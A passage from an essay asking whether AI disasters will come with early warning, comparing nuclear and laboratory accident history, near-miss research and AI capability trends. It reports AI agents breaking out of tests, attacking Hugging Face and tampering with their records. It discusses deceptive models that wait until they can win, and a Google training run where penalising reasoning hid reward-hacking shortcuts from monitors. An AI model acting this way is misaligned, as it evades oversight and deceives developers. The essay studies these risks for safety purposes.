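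The kind of remedy seems to have mattered more. Physical changes kept working when somebody was careless. Los Alamos put a quarter of a mile between people and the core, process plants bought vessels too narrow for a chain reaction, and smallpox laboratories destroyed their virus. The remedies that failed included a ban on working alone, a minimum number of control rods and an offer of vaccination, which all depended on people remembering and obeying them. American reactors are a partial exception, since much of the response to Three Mile Island was better training and instructions. But the industry also built simulators and had inspectors check that the changes lasted.

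In these cases, someone was also responsible for preventing the next accident. Process plants hired criticality specialists, and WHO staff counted the laboratories holding smallpox. The NCSD Education Committee lists stronger oversight and a "healthy questioning attitude" among its reasons for the fall in criticality accidents. But such a job does little good without independence. Bedson sat on the national group that approved his own laboratory, and JCO's managers changed their procedure without asking their safety division.

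Open publication helped people who were already looking. Specialists abroad could learn from Los Alamos's catalogue, and outsiders could use dated records to check what OpenAI knew and when.

Owners' self-interest may also have helped. In the 1950s a plant could restart within days of a criticality accident. Since the mid-1970s, according to the American Nuclear Society, an accident has tended to close a plant for a very long time, and some plants have never reopened. Owners therefore have a strong reason to prevent accidents. They also have a reason to hide them, although criticality accidents are harder to hide than most.

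There are too few successes to separate these causes. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* recommends studying what went right at nuclear plants as well as what went wrong, because severe accidents are rare. Still, comparing the successes with the failures rules out some easy explanations, such as that publishing an accident report is enough.

### Why a near miss can make people bolder

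Psychologists and management researchers have studied this problem with far more data than a table of 20 cases. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people who worked for NASA to read about a project manager's decisions and rate the manager. The decisions had ended in success, failure or a near miss, where chance had prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

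In a second set of experiments, participants chose between options with different risks. In one experiment, they played a computer game in which they managed a vehicle's daily operations and looked up estimates of the damage to its wheels. The supplement by Dillon and Tinsley shows that everyone saw the same data on failures, but only some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People who knew about the near misses tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

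Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable if the frequency of the hazard is already well known. Suppose that harm occurs only when a hazard arises, and then only by bad luck. An engineer has seen the hazard once in ten runs, without harm, and knows of one other case elsewhere, which did harm. The estimated risk per run is 1/10 × 1/2, or 5%. In the next run the hazard arises again without harm. The engineer has now seen the hazard in 2 of 11 runs, and 1 of the 3 known cases did harm, so the estimate rises to 2/11 × 1/3, or about 6.1%. But if long records had already established that the hazard arises in a tenth of all runs, the near miss would change only the estimated chance that the hazard does harm, and the estimated risk per run would fall to 1/10 × 1/3, or about 3.3%.

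A near miss should worry people when it shows that a hazard is more common than they thought, and it may reassure them when it shows that their defences work. This doesn't justify the extra risk that players took in Dillon and Tinsley's game, because they had the same failure data as everyone else and were acting on how they felt.

How people interpret a near miss also affects what they do. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when near misses make people complacent and when they make them careful. As AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* summarises the researchers' distinction, people may see a near miss as "resilient", meaning that their precautions worked, or as "vulnerable", meaning that only luck saved them. People who take the first view then take fewer precautions, while those who take the second take about the same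 precautions as they would have without a near miss. Even a frightening near miss therefore seems to prevent complacency more than it adds caution.

### Rockets, airlines and liver transplants

Research on real organisations is more encouraging, at least about learning from failures. In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They found that past failures improved later launches more than past successes did, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. They also found that the size of a failure and an organisation's earlier experience affected how much it learned.

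*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found a mixture of learning and complacency. It used data from 1990 to 2007, which covered 64 airlines according to The Enterprise. Airlines became safer after accidents, including those of other airlines. They also became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses.

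Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives two conditions for airlines to learn from a near miss: it has to fit a recognised category, and people have to know that events in that category have caused accidents before. Fire on board and ice on the wings meet both conditions, according to Newswise, whereas airlines paid less attention when an aircraft rolled along a runway after it should have stopped. Airlines therefore learned most from near misses that resembled past disasters, and a danger that has never caused a crash would get the least attention.

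Counting near misses more accurately does not settle what they mean. One month of monitoring at four airports recorded 40 occasions on which two aircraft on the ground were within three seconds of a possible collision, and no actual collisions. Georgetown University's figures give Atlanta 8.3 such situations for every 100,000 encounters between aircraft and Minneapolis–St. Paul 9.3, which makes Atlanta's rate about 11% lower, although the university says they were 31% more frequent at Atlanta. Even a reliable difference could mean either that the airport with the higher rate was more dangerous or that its staff were better at handling aircraft close together.

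*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* raises a more serious problem with the method used in the rocket study and several others. The method predicts each outcome from the number of earlier successes and failures. Between failures, the failure count stays the same while successes accumulate until the next failure. A high success count is therefore associated with failure even when every outcome is random, and the calculation makes earlier failures look helpful.

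To test this, the researchers generated 1,000 sets of 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure. No learning was possible, but most sets showed a statistically significant sign of it. When they applied the method to data from real liver transplants, the apparent learning was about half as large as in random data that imitated the transplants.

They then used a method without this flaw on 111,719 American transplants. If a patient died within a day of the operation, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day too, compared with an average risk of 1.1%, though the margin of error was wide. Deaths further back made no detectable difference, so there was no direct sign of learning.

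This is a good reason to treat the rocket result as suggestive rather than established. It does not refute Madsen and Desai, as *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* acknowledges, because their model differed in some details that may have reduced the problem. The transplant test also looked back over at most ten operations, which took about three months on average, so it could easily miss the effect of a hospital holding an inquiry and changing its procedures a year later.

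### Why the findings conflict

Some of the conflict is only apparent, because Dillon and Tinsley studied near misses and Madsen and Desai studied launches that had failed outright. Organisations put far more work into understanding disasters than near misses, few of which get anything like the investigation that followed the break-up of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

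The visibility of failures probably explains more. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) points out that failed launches are hard to conceal. Many workplace failures are easy to hide, and staff have reason to hide them. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but estimated that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. Edmondson concludes that many failures go unreported for this reason, and the falsified log at Mayak fits her account.

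Individuals may also learn from failure differently than organisations do. Staats and Gino studied heart surgeons, using much the same method as the rocket study, and found that surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. After a failure, an organisation can replace equipment, write new rules or give the work to somebody else, but a patient's death may only make a surgeon less confident.

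The airline results fit the accident cases best. The incidents of 2014 and July 2026 injured nobody, yet governments or companies acted within months. Those incidents involved anthrax, smallpox, deadly influenza and computer hacking, which people already feared. Relief valves had also stuck open before Three Mile Island, but this had never led to a core melting, and it prompted no similar response.

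## Whether the record carries over to AI built in stages

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can match an AI near miss to a past AI disaster, as airlines can match a fire on board to earlier crashes. Any prediction of whether an AI catastrophe will come with early warning has to rest on how the systems behave and how companies build them.

### Why weaker systems might fail first

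Developers run huge numbers of copies of their models, so even rare misbehaviour tends to show up. If a model has a one in a million chance of doing something alarming in each task, it has about a 99.995% chance of doing so at least once in ten million tasks. A few hundred tests before release would almost certainly miss it. Anthropic's first search of its records in July 2026 found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000.

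There are also reasons to think weaker systems will fail visibly. AI abilities are uneven, so a model that writes excellent software may be poor at judging whether anyone is watching. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model with aims of its own might act before it is strong enough to succeed because it expects its developers to retrain it if it waits. And an AI system can steal money or shut down a hospital without being able to do anything worse.

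However, the calculation assumes that a model's chance of misbehaving does not depend on whether the misbehaviour would succeed. The equivalent assumption holds for uranium solution, which becomes critical whenever the conditions are right. But an AI system that behaved well until it was sure of winning would not fail visibly before then, so observing it on ten million tasks would give no more warning than observing it on ten.

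### Between too weak and too strong

In a forum discussion he opened in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI could give a useful warning only within a very narrow range of ability. A system below that range could not do enough damage to scare people, and one above it would succeed if it tried to take over. He was looking for an event that would change the minds of half of all sceptics. He thought little short of an attempted takeover would do that, since sceptics could dismiss an AI that embezzled money as an isolated case.

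One person replied that persuading half of all sceptics is a very high bar, since even Covid-19 would probably not persuade that many that a pandemic could end humanity. They also asked whether the range is narrow for humans, many of whom can kill people or terrify a country without being able to take one over. They predicted that AI employees would embezzle, AI assistants would threaten their users and AI soldiers would desert. They gave only a 10–20% chance that AI systems would be so united in their ambitions that the only frightening event would be a failed takeover. Kokotajlo accepted much of this, and added that a series of small events could persuade sceptics as well as one large one.

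Events have so far supported the reply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed companies and politicians, although they were nowhere near able to take over a country. But the reply also predicted, less comfortingly, that developers would gradually eliminate other failures until the only ones left were those in which an AI waits patiently before betraying people.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who want governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, doubt that a series of small incidents will give enough warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect each escape attempt to be slightly more competent than the last but to get less attention, because people will already have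 heard about similar attempts. In August 2025 they described the world's response to the existing warning signs as a collective shrug.

That description no longer fits the leading developers, which paused work and added monitoring after July 2026. But Dillon and Tinsley's experiments support the worry about habit. People who knew about earlier near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

### Learning the wrong lesson

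Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that developers could learn enough from an accident. They compare AI with Apollo 1, the spacecraft in which a fire killed three astronauts during a 1967 rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every component and traced the fire to a probable fault in the wiring near a leaking coolant line. NASA later landed on the moon in six of seven attempts. AI developers, by contrast, retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

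This criticism was fair in 2025 and is still partly true. In 2026 OpenAI traced some of its agents' behaviour to rewards they had received in training, which is closer to a proper accident inquiry than Soares and Yudkowsky allowed for. But Anthropic changed its diagnosis of its own incidents within six weeks and could not establish what its models had believed.

Even if people correctly identify what caused a disaster involving a weak AI system, they might respond in the wrong way, by speeding up work on a stronger one. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a terrorist who uses AI to create a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

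Whether that would be a mistake depends on what the main danger is. People who worry mostly about terrorists could reasonably want better defences, including ones that use AI, but those who think superintelligence would kill everyone, as Soares and Yudkowsky do, would see the same defences as a step towards that larger disaster. Both sides can explain the accident, so it cannot settle their disagreement.

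Their historical example is Covid-19. They wrote in 2025 that gain-of-function research continued with few restrictions, even though it might have caused the pandemic. The United States has since banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments, which weakens the example, but the ban came more than six years after the pandemic began and applies only to US federal money.

### An attack on essential services as a warning

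Some researchers who favour a halt have proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. One of their scenarios is a cyberattack, carried out mostly by AI, that cuts off a service people depend on. The assessments below use their conditions and much of their reasoning.

| Condition | Would the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | Yes. Attackers have disrupted power and fuel supplies before, and AI has already done most of the work in some break-ins. |
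| It comes early enough | Unclear. This depends on how quickly AI becomes capable of something worse. |
| It makes a strong impression | Yes, if people lose the service for long enough to notice. |
| It is sudden | Unclear. Attacks may become worse so gradually that people get used to them. |
| It is unexpected | Probably not, unless it is unusually severe. Experts and films have predicted such attacks for years. |
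| People attribute it to AI | Probably. AI works at a speed that can give it away, and its developer may have records. |
| It turns people against further AI development | Probably not. The obvious response is to use AI for defence. |
| A suitable response is ready | Unclear. This depends on preparation rather than on the attack. |

An attack's technical seriousness matters less here than how much it disrupts daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued for petrol.

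The scenario fails mainly on the seventh condition, which assumes that the right response is to restrain AI development. People can want better isolation of AI tests, or a law on reporting incidents, without being hostile to AI. Some of the other conditions also seem inessential. The American laboratory incidents of 2014 infected nobody and barely affected most people's lives, yet the government paused funding within months. The conditions are more useful for finding how a particular warning might fail than for predicting whether any warning will succeed.

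### Tenfold in a year

Even a warning that meets most of these conditions may come too late if AI improves faster than people can respond. METR, the nonprofit that took part in the investigation of OpenAI's agents, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and now reaches up to 27 hours for public models.

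A year contains 12 ÷ 3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, which multiply the length by about ten. If the trend continues, a remedy that takes a year and is designed for models with a 27-hour limit will arrive when models can do tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The older fields' remedies would look like this at the same rate:

| Remedy | Time it took | Growth in AI task length over the same time |
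|---|---|---|
| Narrow pipes for the Los Alamos plutonium plant, as planned in 1958 | 6–8 months | 3 to 5 times |
| Remote control of experiments after Slotin's accident | almost 11 months | about 8 times |
| Britain's Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, after the London smallpox outbreak | about 32 months | about 500 times |
| National criticality standards, counted from the first reported process accident | more than 10 years | more than 10 billion times |

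The last figure is absurd because it implies tasks that would take a person over 30 million years. The trend must slow down, or the measure must stop meaning anything, long before then. But the comparison does show that the engineers who wrote the criticality standards could rely on plutonium not becoming easier to set off as production grew, so a pipe that was narrow enough in 1955 was still narrow enough in 1965.

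The same arithmetic can convert Kokotajlo's narrow range into a length of time. Suppose the first AI system able to cause a catastrophe can do tasks *R* times as long as the first system to give a clear warning could. People then have 3.6 × log₂*R* months to respond. That is just under six months if *R* is 3, a year if it is 10 and two years if it is 100. Nobody knows *R*, and task length may be a poor measure of how dangerous a system is.

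There is also some doubt about the trend itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of more than two. A 10% change in the doubling time would put yearly growth between 8 and 13 times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold rise in task length therefore does not always represent the same amount of progress, though the relationship is steadier for tasks longer than half an hour, where the best models now are.

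A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and that a two-hour task is one a newcomer could do in two hours, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task length is 33 times that of the tasks AI completes at OpenAI and 41 times that of those at Google. The length of tasks completed at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. If Naam is right, people have more time to respond than the tenfold figure suggests.

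But the pace has already increased once. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, or roughly threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, noted that growth had since reached about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. AI may also be speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase.

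### Two hacking tests, seven months apart

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a second measure of pace, closer to a dangerous ability. It builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a 32-step attack that takes human professionals about 20 hours.

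AISI then built harder networks. The hardest took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all 12 of its runs in November, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

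AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so these results do not show that the models could defeat a well-run company's defenses. Still, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the change since April a rapid advance and reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, so within four months of that warning OpenAI had to contain models that were much better at hacking.

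AISI needed five months to build the test, and that time also counts as response time. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by a factor of about 2.6 in five months, so a test designed to challenge today's models may be too easy by the time it is ready.

### When correcting a fault hides it

People who respond fast may also remove the sign of a problem without fixing the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this happened at Google. A training run penalised a model for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

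Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, an increase in line with the signs in its solutions. The number of shortcuts it did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. A researcher who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, even though it had grown by about a quarter and become much harder to see.

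This was one small run of a model that Google did not release. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, and the amount of discussion in that run stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the discussion to stop. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

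The engineer who falsified a log at Mayak also made a dangerous vessel look safe on paper, but he did it deliberately. Google's model need not have intended to hide anything, because training made the penalised words less common. So developers could produce a system that gives no warning even if it has no plan to deceive them. The monitors that OpenAI and others now rely on would be less useful for such a system, because they read what models write.

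### Advantages over nuclear plants and laboratories

AI developers have some advantages over the people who investigated the older accidents. They can keep a full record of what a model wrote and did, whereas at Sverdlovsk the KGB confiscated the hospital records and outsiders had to read gravestones. Some agents tampered with their records in July, but a developer can store copies where its models cannot reach them.

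Outsiders may still see only part of the record. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

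Developers can also repeat an AI accident under different conditions. Anthropic reran its incidents with different evidence and with newer models, whereas nobody could rerun Chernobyl with different control rods. Developers can therefore learn from one incident what might otherwise take dozens. The method works less well if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and least well for a patient, deceptive model.

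A third advantage is that only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a lesson has to reach only a few organisations. WHO had to deal with at least 75 smallpox laboratories. But other developers are close behind, and some publish their models for anyone to download. These open models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and AISI's later tests showed smaller gaps. Once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer cannot recall it the way a laboratory could destroy its smallpox virus.

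Companies and countries also have reasons not to share what they know about safety. Hatz describes a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The study found that sharing complex safety technology required a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Anthropic's redactions suggest that AI companies within one country face the same problem.

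### Deciding in advance

If a warning may leave only a few months, people can save time by agreeing on the response beforehand. The slow parts are drafting a rule, arguing about it and building the equipment, and people can start all of them before an accident. At METR's rate, task length would grow tenfold while a remedy took a year to come into effect, and shortening that to a month would reduce the growth to about 1.2 times.

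Soares and Yudkowsky would rather governments acted now, but they agree that any warning will be more useful if people have prepared. Their example is the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and now had an excuse. This supports the claim that prepared plans get adopted after a shock, but it also shows that they may be adopted even if they don't fit what happened.

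One protection is to write down in advance which evidence would trigger which response, so that developers can act without waiting for a disaster or arguing about whether one has happened. OpenAI had defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability before Astra came close to it, and its rules required the company to slow down when Astra did. OpenAI used the time partly to make the model harder to trick. It reports that in tests with requests designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

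Vaguer promises are less useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that much stronger action may become necessary if there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. That position is reasonable, but it does not specify what evidence would be enough, so he and his critics could disagree about whether a particular incident justified such action.

Governments can prepare too, but having a plan ready does not guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Hatz reports that between 1944 and 1951 leading politicians and scientists seriously discussed giving an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed as the Cold War began, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that preserved the current leader's advantage might fail for the same reason, no matter how frightening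 the accident that prompted it.

The hardest part of an advance commitment is choosing the trigger. A trigger set too high, as in laws that define a catastrophe by 50 deaths, may go off too late. If it is too low, harmless alerts will keep stopping work until staff find ways around it. Developers can reduce this problem by matching the response to the evidence, for example by pausing one test after a single severe alert and a whole class of training after a confirmed escape. Somebody also needs the authority to carry out the response and a reason to do it when a competitor has not stopped.
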